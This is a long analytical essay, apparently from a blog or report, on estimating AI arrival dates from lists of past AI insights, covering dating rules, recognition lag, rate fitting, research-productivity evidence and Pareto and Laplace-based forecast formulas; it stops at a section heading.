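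Kuhn argued that discovering a new kind of thing takes time because it means recognising both that something exists and what it is. He thought it safe to say that nobody had discovered oxygen before 1774 and that somebody had by 1777 or shortly afterwards, but that any exact date between those limits would be arbitrary. For X-rays the limits were much closer together, at 8 November and 28 December 1895. He allowed that a discovery could happen in an instant if scientists already had all the concepts they needed, but then the phenomenon would not be of a new sort.

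Many AI techniques are closer to that last case, because one paper describes the method, names it and reports a test. Backpropagation (reverse-mode automatic differentiation applied to neural networks) has a history more like oxygen's. Control engineers worked out the core calculation around 1960. Seppo Linnainmaa described the general algorithm in a 1970 master's thesis about rounding errors, without applying it to neural networks. Paul Werbos discussed related ideas in a 1974 thesis and published an application to neural networks in 1982. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed that networks trained this way could form useful internal representations, and the method spread.

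Attention came into use faster. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio presented a working translation system in their September 2014 paper, and Google was using attention in its public translation service by late 2016. An earlier date is arguable here too, because researchers showed in 2021 that a simplified form of the transformer's attention is mathematically equivalent to a type of network that Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed in the early 1990s.

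| Dating rule | Backpropagation | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Conception | 1970, or about 1960 counting control theory | 2014, or the early 1990s counting Schmidhuber's networks |
| Publication for neural networks | 1982 | 2014 |
| Persuasive demonstration | 1986 | 2014 |
| Wide use | About 1990 | 2016 or 2017 |

If every idea took equally long to spread, the choice of dating rule would shift the curve in time without changing its slope. But the delay may have shrunk. Counting from the later conception dates in the table, backpropagation took about 20 years to reach wide use and attention took about 3. Suppose that ideas appeared at a steady 2 a year from 1970 to 2014 while the delay fell steadily from 20 years to 3. Those 88 ideas would have come into wide use between 1990 and 2017, at about 3.3 a year. A forecaster who dated ideas by wide use would therefore overestimate how fast they were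 appearing. Two famous examples don't prove that delays shrank this much, but they are reason enough not to date by wide use.

The best date for an insight is the year of the first publication that meets the inclusion rule, which gives 1982 for backpropagation and 2014 for attention. The compiler can also record the earliest and latest defensible years and repeat the forecast with each.

### Ideas with several discoverers

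David Parker and Yann LeCun also arrived at versions of backpropagation in the mid-1980s. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. Kelly (2010) says they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. Next Big Idea Club's *Multiple Inventions You Never Knew Existed* quotes their remark that the list could be considerably longer. In 1961 Merton went further, proposing that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples and that those made only once are the ones that need explaining (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

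How often people make the same discovery independently matters to an insight count because a rate of discovery is easier to extrapolate if it depends on the state of the field rather than on which few people happen to work in it. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy argues that a list of examples only shows that multiple discovery is possible, since nobody made a matching list of ideas that had one discoverer. Better data suggest that multiple discovery is rare in ordinary research. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had anticipated their current project, which Clancy converts to about 2.5% over a project's whole life. In structural biology, where researchers submit almost every protein model to a shared database, the figure was 2.9%. He calculates that if the chance of someone else discovering an idea is 2–3% a year, an idea that its discoverer drops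 is more likely than not to stay unpublished for 20 years.

These figures cover ordinary papers, and Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big. An insight list contains only big ideas, so a compiler should expect far more duplicates than 3 in 100. She should give each idea a single entry, dated by the earliest version that meets the rule, even if that version had no influence. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, noted that a published idea often goes unnoticed until someone rediscovers it, and that repeated discovery improves its chance of being noticed. An idea that only one person published and nobody noticed is unlikely to be on anyone's list.

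### Why the last decade looks thin

Recognition lag is the time between an advance's publication and its acceptance as important enough to list. Suppose that AI research has produced 2 insights a year for 75 years, or 150 in all. Suppose also that the lag averages 10 years and follows an exponential distribution, which means that an overlooked insight has the same chance of recognition every year, however long it has waited. The number of insights awaiting recognition then settles at the yearly rate multiplied by the average lag, or 2 × 10 = 20, so even a perfectly diligent compiler would find only 130 of the 150.

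Most of the 20 unrecognised insights are recent. The share of insights still unrecognised after *t* years is e^(−t/10), which is 37% after 10 years and 14% after 20. Applying this share to each year gives a list with about 7 insights from the last decade, 15 from the one before and 18 from the one before that, although each decade really had 20. The cumulative count would flatten at the end and lower the fitted rate, even though the true rate had not changed.

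If the average lag were 3 years, only 6 insights would be missing and the list would include about 14 from the last decade. Nobody has good figures for the lag in AI, and it surely varies from idea to idea. Researchers took up the transformer within about a year, while backpropagation took much longer to catch on. Someone compiling a list can estimate the lag roughly by comparing lists from different times, such as the editions of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, published from 1995 to 2020. Ideas that were already in print in 1995 but first appear in a later edition give some sense of how long recognition takes.

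The forecaster could in principle correct for the lag by dividing each year's count by the share of that year's insights that should be recognisable by now. If the average lag is 10 years, this is reasonable for insights ten years old, of which 63% should be recognisable. It doesn't work for last year's insights, because only about 10% would be recognisable. Each one listed would then count as ten, so a single doubtful entry could add ten insights to the estimate.

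### Ideas that drop off the list

Recognition of an insight can also fade. In 2006 researchers found they could train deep networks by first training each layer separately on unlabelled data. Many people credited this method with reviving research on deep networks, and a list from 2010 would almost certainly have included it. Within a few years developers could train deep networks without it, and someone compiling a list today might never come across it. Whole lines of research have lost recognition too, including much of the work on expert systems.

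This hindsight selection removes more from the older record because recent dead ends are not yet recognizable as such. If a quarter of all insights lead nowhere and are forgotten after 20 years, a field that steadily produces 2 a year will show 1.5 a year in its older record and 2 a year in its recent one, ignoring recognition lag. That lag thins the recent record, so the two errors partly cancel. A list can therefore look like a straight line even if the field did not produce insights at a steady rate.

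The remedy is to use sources from the time, such as conference proceedings, early textbook editions, and surveys in which researchers explained what excited them. A forecaster could instead count only the ideas that lasted, but she would then need to guess how many recent entries will last.

### Comparing two compilers

None of these precautions shows whether the compiler's judgement is repeatable. To test that, two people should apply the rule separately to the same candidates. Suppose that, out of 100 candidates, both people accept 30 and both reject 50. They disagree about the other 20, with each accepting 10 that the other rejects.

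They agree on 80%, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Each accepts 40 of the 100. Two people who accepted 40% at random would both accept 16% and both reject 36%, so they would agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the pair achieved. They beat chance by 28 percentage points out of a possible 48, so kappa is 28 ÷ 48, or 0.58. A common rule of thumb calls this moderate agreement. Comparing totals would have hidden the disagreement, because both lists have 40 entries.

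Kappa depends on which candidates go into the test. If someone adds 900 papers that nobody would accept, raw agreement rises to 98% and kappa to 0.74, although the two compilers still disagree about the same 20 advances. The share of entries accepted by at least one compiler that were accepted by both is also worth reporting, and it is 30 out of 50 with or without the added papers. The dates of the disputed entries matter too, because if most of them are recent, the disagreement changes the rate much more than the total.

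### Estimating what both compilers missed

If the two compilers search for candidates separately, they can estimate how many candidates both missed from the overlap between their lists. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of them appear in a second catch.

Suppose one compiler lists 60 insights and the other lists 50, with 30 on both lists. The first compiler found 30 of the second's 50, or 60%. If her 60 entries are also 60% of all the insights, there are 100 in total. The two lists together contain 80 different insights, so about 20 would be on neither.

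This only works if an insight's presence on one list makes it no more likely to be on the other, which is rarely true. Compilers read the same textbooks and timelines. If half the overlap in the example came from a shared source, the overlap from independent searching would be 15, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 200. Fame causes a similar error even when the compilers share no sources. If each compiler had a 90% chance of listing each of 50 famous insights and a 10% chance of listing each of 150 obscure ones, each list would have about 60 entries, with about 42 in common. The formula would then give about 86 insights instead of the actual 200.

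Other errors make the estimate too high. If one compiler specialises in neural networks and the other in logic, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. Compilers may also miss a match because they describe the same insight in different words or divide it differently. Failing to match 5 of the 30 shared entries raises the estimate from 100 to 120. Compilers should therefore settle the matching before calculating the estimate, and start from sources that are as different as possible, such as old conference proceedings for one and interviews for the other.

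The estimate of 100 also covers only insights that somebody could recognise today, so it leaves out recent ones whose importance isn't yet clear.

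## Fitting a rate of discovery to the cumulative count

Once the insights are dated, the forecaster needs a yearly rate of discovery. The Median Group used the slope of a straight line fitted to the cumulative count since 1945. Epoch AI gives two reasons to doubt that the rate is constant. It will fall if researchers found the easy insights first, making the forecast too early, or rise if growing investment speeds up discovery, making the forecast too late. It is hard to tell from the graph which is happening, because a cumulative count tends to look straight in both cases.

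### Why a cumulative count looks straight

Suppose the yearly rate triples steadily, from 1 insight a year to 3, over 75 years. After *t* years the list has *t* + *t*²/75 entries, which comes to 150 at the end. The best straight line through this curve is 2*t* − 12.5. Its R-squared, the share of the variation that the line accounts for, is about 0.98, which most people would call an excellent fit. A rate that fell from 3 to 1 would give exactly the same R-squared, and one that climbed from zero would still give 0.94. R-squared is high in all three cases because each cumulative count includes all the earlier entries, so any count that keeps going up will follow a rising line fairly closely.

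The line's slope is 2 insights a year, the average over the whole period, but by the end the field is producing 3 a year. A forecaster who used the slope to estimate when the remaining 150 insights will arrive would therefore start from a rate a third too low.

The true count departs from the line in a pattern that R-squared does not measure. It is about 12 above the line at both ends of the record and about 6 below it in the middle, whereas a falling rate would produce the opposite pattern. The rise in the rate is clearer when the record is split in half, with about 56 insights in the first half and 94 in the second. If the rate had been constant, the difference between the halves would have a standard deviation (its typical size from chance alone) of about 12, the square root of 150. The actual difference is 38, or roughly three standard deviations, and chance would produce a gap that large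 in about one list in 500.

Regression software also overstates the precision of the slope. It treats the yearly points as independent, although a year with unusually many insights raises every later point. For a list that grows by an average of 2 insights a year for 75 years, the software would typically report a standard error of about 0.02 on the slope, when the true figure is about 0.18.

### Fitting the yearly counts

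A better method uses the number of new insights each year. The usual starting point is a Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. If the rate is λ a year, the probability of *k* insights in a year is λ^*k* e^(−λ) / *k*!. At 2 a year, about 14% of years have no insights and 5% have five or more. A 75-year list would then contain about ten years with none and four with five or more even if the average rate stayed constant, so a short gap between insights is not evidence of stagnation.

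To fit a curve, the forecaster works out how many insights the curve predicts for each year, calculates the probability of each year's actual count given that prediction, and multiplies the probabilities together. She then adjusts the curve to make the product as large as possible. She can fit a constant rate, one that changes by a fixed amount each year, and one that changes by a fixed percentage each year, and then compare the results.

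The table does this for the example of a tripling rate, in 15-year blocks to save space. Its counts have no random scatter, but in a real list the count for each block would typically differ from the true curve by five or six insights.

| | Listed insights | Constant rate | Fixed yearly increase | Fixed yearly percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–15 | 18 | 30 | 18 | 19 |
| Years 16–30 | 24 | 30 | 24 | 23 |
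| Years 31–45 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 29 |
| Years 46–60 | 36 | 30 | 36 | 35 |
| Years 61–75 | 42 | 30 | 42 | 43 |
| Yearly rate at the end | | 2 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Years until 150 more | | 75 | 42 | 36 |
| Years until 1,000 more | | 500 | 184 | 122 |

A discovery rate that rises by a fixed amount each year makes these counts about 470 times as probable as a constant rate does. The usual penalty for having one more adjustable number divides that by only about 2.7, so the constant rate still fits much worse. If the rate instead grows by a fixed percentage, the estimate is 1.4% a year, give or take 0.4 points, which also makes a constant or falling rate unlikely. The two rising curves fit almost equally well, so the list gives no reason to prefer one. The choice between them hardly matters if 150 insights are missing, but it moves the forecast date by about 60 years if 1,000 are.

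Such tests need a long list. With 30 entries instead of 150, the same tripling of the rate would give about 11 in the first half and 19 in the second, a difference of only 1.4 standard deviations. Dividing insights more finely lengthens the list and makes the evidence look stronger, but it adds no information about the rate. If the compiler splits each of the 150 insights into four, the difference between the halves grows to six standard deviations.

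Splitting one insight into several violates the Poisson assumption of independence. So does real clustering, which is likely because one good idea often makes several others possible. A forecaster can check for this by comparing the variance of the yearly counts with their mean, which should be about equal in a Poisson process. If the variance is twice the mean, a trend that seemed three standard deviations from zero is only about two, which makes it doubtful. Recognition lag also lowers the counts for the last decade or so, which makes any rise in the rate harder to see.

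Mathematics has a real series to which a rate can be fitted. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looks for recent changes of slope in many records of discovery. One is the mathematician Ben Green's list of 100 open problems, in circulation since 2018. Green judged these problems worth solving before anyone solved them, which is an advantage over a list of insights. METR counts 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, a steady rate of just under two a year. By mid-August 2026 it had found three more results, one of which settled only half of a problem. The earlier rate implies about 1.2 in that time, and a Poisson process with that mean would produce three or more about 11% of the time. METR calls this a "possible acceleration", which seems about right.

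In some other lists METR collected, missing or unreliable dates make the rate of discovery hard to estimate. The Open Problems Project, a list of 78 problems in computational geometry, has 17 dated solutions, 13 of them by 2010. Nobody recorded when each problem joined the list, so it is hard to know how many were available to solve at any time, and therefore whether the apparent slowdown after 2010 is real. For the problems posed by Paul Erdős, METR had to take the year of solution from the papers cited, against the advice of the site's maintainer, and treats the resulting acceleration as very weak evidence.

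The rate may also have changed abruptly. Epoch AI fitted curves to four measures of AI capability and compared how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the measures showed a speed-up, and a pair of separate straight lines did best on those three. A forecaster could fit the same shape to yearly insight counts, but she should allow for having chosen the break after seeing the data, because 75 years of random counts usually include a year that looks like a turning point.

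### Where to start the line

The Median Group starts in 1945, which is reasonable because electronic computers date from about then. Starting in 1956 is also reasonable, since Epoch AI describes it as the widely accepted birth year of AI and a natural starting date for Tom Davidson's semi-informative priors model. If year 1 in the example is 1945, starting in 1956 instead raises the average rate from 2 to about 2.15 insights a year and shortens the wait for 150 more insights from 75 years to 70.

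Starting much later has a larger effect. The example averages 2.6 insights a year over the last 30 years and 2.8 over the last 15, and the 15-year average gives a wait of 54 years. A late start brings the estimate closer to the current rate but makes it noisier. The 15-year average is based on only 42 insights and has a margin of about 0.4 a year, compared with 0.16 for the full record. When the rate is changing, it is better to keep the whole record and fit the change than to discard the early years.

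A long early period with almost no insights can dominate the average rate of discovery. Suppose the first of the 150 insights came from Han China in about the year 100, a start date nobody would propose. The average up to 2018 would be 0.08 a year, and at that rate the next 150 would take another 1,900 years.

An incomplete early record can also create a trend by itself. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that patents and papers had become much less disruptive over several decades. *Is There a Secular Decline in Disruptive Patents?* (2023) attributes the patent result mainly to the exclusion of citations to patents from before 1976. This would remove most of the references from a 1980 patent but very few from a 2005 patent. Later patents would then seem to cite the 1980 patent and none of its predecessors, making it look more disruptive than it was. Restoring the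 missing citations made the decline much smaller.

VUB (2026), a Brussels university, has since announced a paper in *Nature* by its own researchers under the title "Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption". INSEAD, the business school whose team led the reply, says that Park and his co-authors still found a large decline when they reran the analysis with the critics' data, measure and statistical model, and that a fifth of the works in the critics' sample were not research. Both accounts come from interested parties, and the decline could be real even if it is partly an artefact. Specialists with millions of records have disputed for three years how much of the trend is real. An insight list has only a couple of hundred entries, and its early decades depend on what historians and textbook authors chose to keep.

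### Output against effort

If the number of people looking for insights is growing, a constant rate of discovery means that each person finds fewer on average. AI Impacts' *AI conference attendance* (2019) found that attendance at six of the largest AI conferences grew by an average of 21% a year from 2011 to 2018, a 3.76-fold increase to 27,396. If researchers produced 2 insights a year throughout, the annual rate per thousand attendees fell from about 0.27 to 0.07.

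The fall looks much steeper under some measures of effort than others. Stanford HAI's *The AI Index Report 2019* says that the yearly volume of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by more than 300% between 1998 and 2018. At a constant rate, that is about 7% a year, or a 1.6-fold increase over seven years. The report also says that NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, expected 13,500 people in 2019, more than nine times as many as in 2012. So effort may have grown 1.6-fold, 3.8-fold or ninefold in about seven years. Later attendance figures are harder to use. Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* warns that virtual and hybrid conferences draw larger crowds that are difficult to count, and attributes a spike in attendance at ICML in 2021 to the conference being online.

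Attendance may also be a poor guide to effort because conferences fill up with students, recruiters and engineers who come to learn about existing ideas. If most insights come from a few hundred people and that group has hardly grown, productivity per serious researcher may not have fallen at all. A straight line would then be a fair extrapolation for as long as the group stays the same size, and the rate would rise if the group grew substantially. This is hard to rule out, but every measure above shows effort growing, and the decline in productivity would disappear entirely only if the number of people producing insights had hardly changed while their field boomed.

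Another possibility is that ideas are getting harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues tested this across the American economy in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They estimated the "effective number of researchers" by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. They then measured research productivity as growth, for example in productivity or crop yields, divided by that number. For the economy as a whole, the effective number of researchers has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. The density of transistors on computer chips has kept doubling about every two years since 1971, but this took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971.

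These factors also depend on which research is counted. The figure for chips is 8 with a narrow definition of relevant research and 352 if only Intel and AMD are included. Productivity in corn breeding fell 52-fold if effort means research on seeds and 12-fold if it includes crop protection. With crop protection included, cotton research became more productive. But nearly every measure shows productivity falling, and the blog Nintil mentions a later study that found the same pattern outside the United States.

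Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense as they were in the early 1970s, so the next doubling would add 32 million times the density of those early chips. Unsurprisingly, this takes more people than the first doubling did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. They had to choose a unit for ideas, and chose a constant percentage improvement.

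The objection doesn't apply to their figures for new drugs, which are also the closest parallel to an insight list. Bloom and colleagues simply counted the drugs American regulators approved each year. That number had very little trend from 1970 to 2014, while research effort rose ninefold. Approvals per unit of effort fell by a factor of 11 up to 2007, then partly recovered, leaving a fivefold decline overall. They warn that a plain count doesn't show how important each drug is, and an insight count has the same weakness.

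If AI insights are getting harder to find at a similar pace, the straight line since 1945 reflects growing effort offsetting growing difficulty, and it will continue only while effort keeps growing. Cold Takes points out that only so much of the population can become innovators, so in the long run a steady pace needs a growing population. For AI the limit could arrive sooner. If finding 2 insights a year takes 21% more conference participants each year, attendance would have to reach about 44 billion after 75 more years. A forecaster would do better to extrapolate effort first, including when its growth must slow, and derive the rate of discovery from that.

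Some of the decline per participant may be due to duplication, because more people work on the same idea in a crowded field. Economists often allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. Bloom and colleagues try three-quarters as a check on their results. This adjustment reduces the 3.76-fold growth in attendance to 2.7-fold, so the fall in productivity is smaller but still large.

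A fixed significance threshold can also hide growth in output, because an insight that barely matches the LSTM and one that is ten times as important each add one to the count. If a larger field produces bigger insights instead of more of them, the count grows no faster even though progress accelerates. A straight line fitted to the count then overestimates the wait, because fewer of the larger insights would cover the remaining distance. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco (2003) considered the same possibility for the long decline in patents per dollar of research. Firms might have been pursuing more valuable patents that cost more to develop, in which case the value per dollar could have held steady or even risen. The bank also considered changes in the patent office's staffing and in firms' incentives to seek patents, which have little to do with how hard it is to invent something.

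But insights can also get smaller while staying above the threshold, and counts without a threshold can be worse. METR tracks the best proven upper bound on the exponent that describes how the number of steps needed to multiply two large matrices grows with their size. The bound fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990. Since 2010 mathematicians have improved it six more times, by a total of 0.0024. Counting every record would make the field look active, even though any sensible threshold would exclude everything after 1990.

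### Counts in other fields

The historian Derek de Solla Price made the best-known attempt to measure the growth of science by counting. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he compared the doubling times of several quantities, including the numbers of journals, abstracts, scientists and important discoveries. The crude size of science doubled every 10 to 15 years, while the number of important discoveries doubled about every 20. Over 60 years, doubling every 15 years makes science 16 times larger, while doubling every 20 makes the number of important discoveries eight times larger.

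Price's curve for journals counted every journal ever founded, including those that had closed, so it overstates how many existed at once. His figure for important discoveries depends on lists historians had made for other purposes. He also didn't expect the growth to last, since at that pace there would eventually be more scientists than people. For AI, his 20-year doubling would mean the cumulative count grew about 13-fold in 75 years. A straight line fitted to that curve would still have an R-squared of 0.90, which is one more reason not to rely on that statistic.

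The philosopher Nicholas Rescher drew a different conclusion in *Scientific Progress* (1978). He proposed that the number of results meeting a standard grows more slowly the higher the standard is, and that the number of first-rate results grows only with the logarithm of the total. If the total grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so Rescher's rule predicts a constant rate of major insights, as the Median Group assumed.

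Rescher's rule also gives the rate of first-rate results when the field stops expanding. If the number of first-rate results is proportional to the logarithm of the number of all results so far, then their yearly rate is proportional to the percentage growth of the total. Suppose the total grows by 7% a year and first-rate results appear at 2 a year. If researchers then keep publishing at the same yearly volume, the total grows by a smaller percentage each year, and the rate of first-rate results drops to about 1.2 a year after ten years and 0.8 after twenty. So a forecaster who uses Rescher's rule to justify a straight line must also expect a slowdown whenever the field stops expanding.

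Rescher's evidence was weaker than his mathematics, because there is no agreed standard for a first-rate result and the people who compile lists of them may have a rough quota in mind. A historian with one chapter for each decade will list about the same number of great discoveries in each, however many scientists were working. Someone compiling a list of AI insights could do the same, and the cumulative count would then follow a straight line even if no law of discovery produced it.

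The physicist Jonathan Huebner argued in *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005) that innovation was in decline. He took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology and divided the number per year by the world's population. He fitted a modified bell curve, which peaked in 1873. He concluded from the area under the curve that humanity had reached 85% of the technology that would ever be economically feasible and would reach 95% in 2038. His second test used American patents per head, which peaked in 1916.

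Huebner acknowledged that there were more innovations in the 20th century than in the 19th, so the decline comes entirely from dividing by population. His latest rate was about 7 events a year per billion people. Adler (2005) wrote in *Entering a dark age of innovation* that the rate was the same in 1600, but because the population had grown, it meant about 43 events a year in 2000 and about 4 in 1600. Huebner calculated that dividing by income per head instead would have made the decline over the 20th century 2.55 times as large.

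World population is a poor measure of research effort, since much of its growth was in places where few people had the chance to do research. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) argued that the people who produce innovations were a shrinking percentage of the world's population. If so, events per head could fall while each innovator produced as much as ever. Huebner had anticipated some of this objection and offered American patent data in response. But Reason magazine (2005) reported that patents per head had fallen to half their peak by 1985 and then recovered to 75% of it by 1999, which doesn't fit a bell curve.

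Other critics quoted by Adler objected to the list itself. The inventor Ray Kurzweil called it arbitrary. Eric Drexler, known for his work on nanotechnology, said it would be better to track capabilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing. John Smart, who studies technological change, thought that machines now did much of the innovating where historians couldn't see it. Huebner replied that anything historians failed to notice was probably minor, but his reply is weaker because historians can be slow to notice things.

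The charge of arbitrariness is only partly fair. The Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?* reports a correlation of 0.853 between Huebner's series and one built from Isaac Asimov's chronology of science. Two historians evidently saw a similar pattern, though any two series that rise for centuries and then fall will correlate strongly, and historians share sources. A less subjective method exists for patents. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* identifies breakthroughs as patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. This method needs later patents for comparison, so it doesn't work for the most recent years.

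Huebner's own list has uneven granularity, with 37 separate entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003. He argued that such entries made his estimate cautious, because deleting minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper. That is true if the older part of the list has fewer minor improvements. His estimate of 85% is more fragile, because it assumes that innovation follows a bell curve. If the rate levels off above zero instead, the same 7,198 events are compatible with an unlimited number still to come.

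## Turning the count into arrival dates with a guess at the fraction found

The forecast depends on the list only through the count-to-rate ratio, *E* = *n*/*r*, where *n* is the number of insights on the list and *r* is the current rate of discovery in insights a year. *E* is the number of years researchers would take to produce the whole list again at today's rate. For the invented list of 150 insights growing by 2 a year, *E* is 75 years.

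### With a single guess

Let *f* be the fraction found. If the *n* known insights are a fraction *f* of the total, the total is *n*/*f*, and *n*/*f* − *n* insights are missing. That is the same as *n*(1 − *f*)/*f*. Dividing by the rate *r* gives the time they will take, and since *n*/*r* is *E*:

wait = *E*(1 − *f*)/*f*

The term (1 − *f*)/*f* is the number of missing insights for each one found. If researchers have found 80% of the insights, one is missing for every four found, so the wait is a quarter of 75 years, or about 19 years. For a list that ends in 2018, that gives an arrival date of late 2036. A guess of 50% gives a wait of 75 years, and a guess of 90% gives about 8 years.

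An error of one percentage point matters little in the middle of the range, where going from 50% to 51% shortens the wait from 75 years to 72. Near either end, one point can cut the wait by about half. Going from 98% to 99% shortens it from 1.5 years to less than one, and going from 1% to 2% shortens it from 7,425 years to 3,675.

### What splitting does to the forecast

Even splitting cancels out in *E*. With every insight split into ten, *E* is 1,500 ÷ 20, which is still 75 years.

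Splitting only the recent insights into smaller entries does change *E*. Suppose the 150 insights arrived at a steady 2 a year over 75 years, and the compiler divides each of the 30 from the last 15 years into three entries. The list grows to 210 entries and the recent rate rises to 6 a year, so *E* falls from 75 years to 35. If half the insights have been found, the wait falls by the same amount, although the history is the same.

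The effect reverses if the forecaster estimates the rate by fitting a straight line to the whole record, as the Median Group did. The extra entries raise the line's slope only from 2 to about 2.4 a year, while the count still rises to 210, so *E* increases to 87 years. Splitting recent work more finely can make the forecast earlier or later, depending on how the forecaster estimates the rate.

### With a spread of guesses

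Most people would rather give a range for *f* than a single value. The wait is at most *t* years if *f* is at least *E*/(*E* + *t*), so the chance of arrival within *t* years is the forecaster's probability that *f* is that high. With *E* at 75 years and a list ending in 2018, arrival by 2030 requires researchers to have found at least 86% of the insights by 2018. Arrival by 2050 requires at least 70%, and arrival by 2100 at least 48%. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that researchers had found at least 70% by 2018 is therefore forecasting a 20% chance of human-level AI by 2050.

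She should not average her guesses at the fraction found before calculating the wait. Suppose she thinks 10%, 50% and 90% are equally likely. Their average is 50%, which gives a wait of 75 years. But the waits for the three guesses are 675, 75 and 8 years, which average 253 years. A single number would leave out her belief that there is a one-in-three chance of arrival within a decade and a one-in-three chance of a wait lasting centuries.

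### The Pareto version

The forecaster can also start from the total number of insights needed, *N*, and describe her uncertainty about it with a Pareto distribution. Let *m* be the smallest total she considers possible. For any number *x* above *m*:

P(*N* > *x*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a*

The exponent *a* controls how quickly large totals become unlikely. Doubling *x* halves the probability that the total exceeds *x* if *a* is 1, but reduces it by only 29% if *a* is 0.5.

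Human-level AI has not arrived, so on the model's assumptions *N* must be greater than *n*. To take this into account, she divides the probability that *N* exceeds *x* by the probability that it exceeds *n*:

P(*N* > *x*, given *N* > *n*) = (*m*/*x*)^*a* ÷ (*m*/*n*)^*a* = (*n*/*x*)^*a*

The minimum *m* cancels out, provided the list is already longer than *m*. After *t* more years the list will have *n* + *rt* entries, and human-level AI will still be missing if *N* is larger than that. The probability of this is (*n*/(*n* + *rt*))^*a*. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by *r* turns *n* into *E* and *rt* into *t*. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of arrival:

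P(arrival within *t* years) = 1 − (*E*/(*E* + *t*))^*a*

For example, a list with 150 insights in 2018 that grows by 2 a year would reach 214 by 2050. If *a* is 1, the chance that the total exceeds 214, given that it exceeds 150, is 150/214, or 70%. That leaves a 30% chance of arrival by 2050.

The exponent *a* determines the chance that the list's next doubling will supply everything still missing. That chance is 1 − 2^(−*a*), however long the list is. Splitting every insight into ten has no effect in this version either, because only proportions matter.

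Choosing *a* also means indirectly guessing *f*. Since *f* is *n*/*N*, the probability that *f* is below some value *y* is *y*^*a*. When *a* is 1, every fraction from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and a smaller *a* favours low fractions. The table starts in 2018 with *E* at 50 years, which would fit a list of 150 insights that now grows by 3 a year.

| Exponent *a* | Chance that the next doubling is enough | Median fraction found | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival by 2100 | Median wait |
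|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 71% | 63% | 86% | 21 years |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 39% | 62% | 50 years |
| 0.5 | 29% | 25% | 22% | 38% | 150 years |
| 0.25 | 16% | 6% | 12% | 22% | 750 years |
| 0.167 | 11% | 1.6% | 8% | 15% | 3,100 years |

Raising *E* from 50 years to 75 with *a* at 1 would lower the chance of arrival by 2050 from 39% to 30%. Lowering *a* from 1 to 0.25 reduces it to 12%. Like the fraction found, *a* is a judgement that the list cannot settle. (For any *a* of 1 or less, the average wait is infinite, so only medians and probabilities are useful.)

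The Pareto version also responds differently to the passage of time. A single guess of 50% made in 2018 gives a fixed date. In the Pareto version, each year without human-level AI is evidence that the total is large. If the list keeps growing steadily, *E* grows by a year every year, and the median date moves two years later each year with *a* at 1, or 63 years later with *a* at 0.167. The formula has no input for how good AI systems have become, so the date moves this much later even in a year of rapid progress, which seems absurd.

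### What the list adds to the age of the field

If insights have arrived at a steady rate since the field began, *n* is that rate multiplied by the field's age, and *E* is the age itself, so the list of insights adds no information beyond that. With *a* at 1, the forecast gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving within as many years as people have already spent on it.

Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives almost the same answer without any list. Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of success, and initially assumed that every possible value of that chance was equally likely. After *k* trials with the same result, the probability of that result next time is (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2).

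*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) applied Laplace's rule to AGI, counting each year since 1956 as a failed trial. After 64 failures, the chance that the next year also fails is 65/66, then 66/67 for the year after, and so on. Multiplying these gives a 65/81 chance of 16 more failures, or about 80%, which leaves a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. The Pareto formula with *a* at 1 and *E* at 64 years gives 1 − 64/80, also 20%. The calculations differ only by the extra 1 in Laplace's rule, which acts as an imaginary failure before the first real one.

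Laplace's rule can also treat insights, rather than years, as the trials. After 150 insights without human-level AI, the chance of 64 more without it is 151/215 by Laplace's rule and 150/214 by the Pareto formula, which both round to 70%. So an insight count with *a* at 1 is essentially Laplace's rule with time measured in insights, and its forecast differs from the year-based one only to the extent that insights have sped up or slowed down. In the earlier example where the yearly rate tripled over 75 years, *E* is 50 years instead of 75, which raises the chance of arrival within 32 years from 30% to 39%. This contribution is modest for so much work, and it depends on the rate at the end of the record, where recognition lag makes the list least reliable.

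A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, Davidson's forum post about his work, linked it to an argument by the astrophysicist Richard Gott. Gott argued that if you come across something at a random point in its existence, there is an even chance that it will last at least as long again. The commenter added that people interested in AI forecasting are not spread evenly over its history. If their number grows exponentially until AGI arrives, the median person lives one doubling before that date. Counting insights makes a similar adjustment when discovery speeds up, because more of the listed insights then fall in recent years.

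### Davidson's alternative to Laplace's rule

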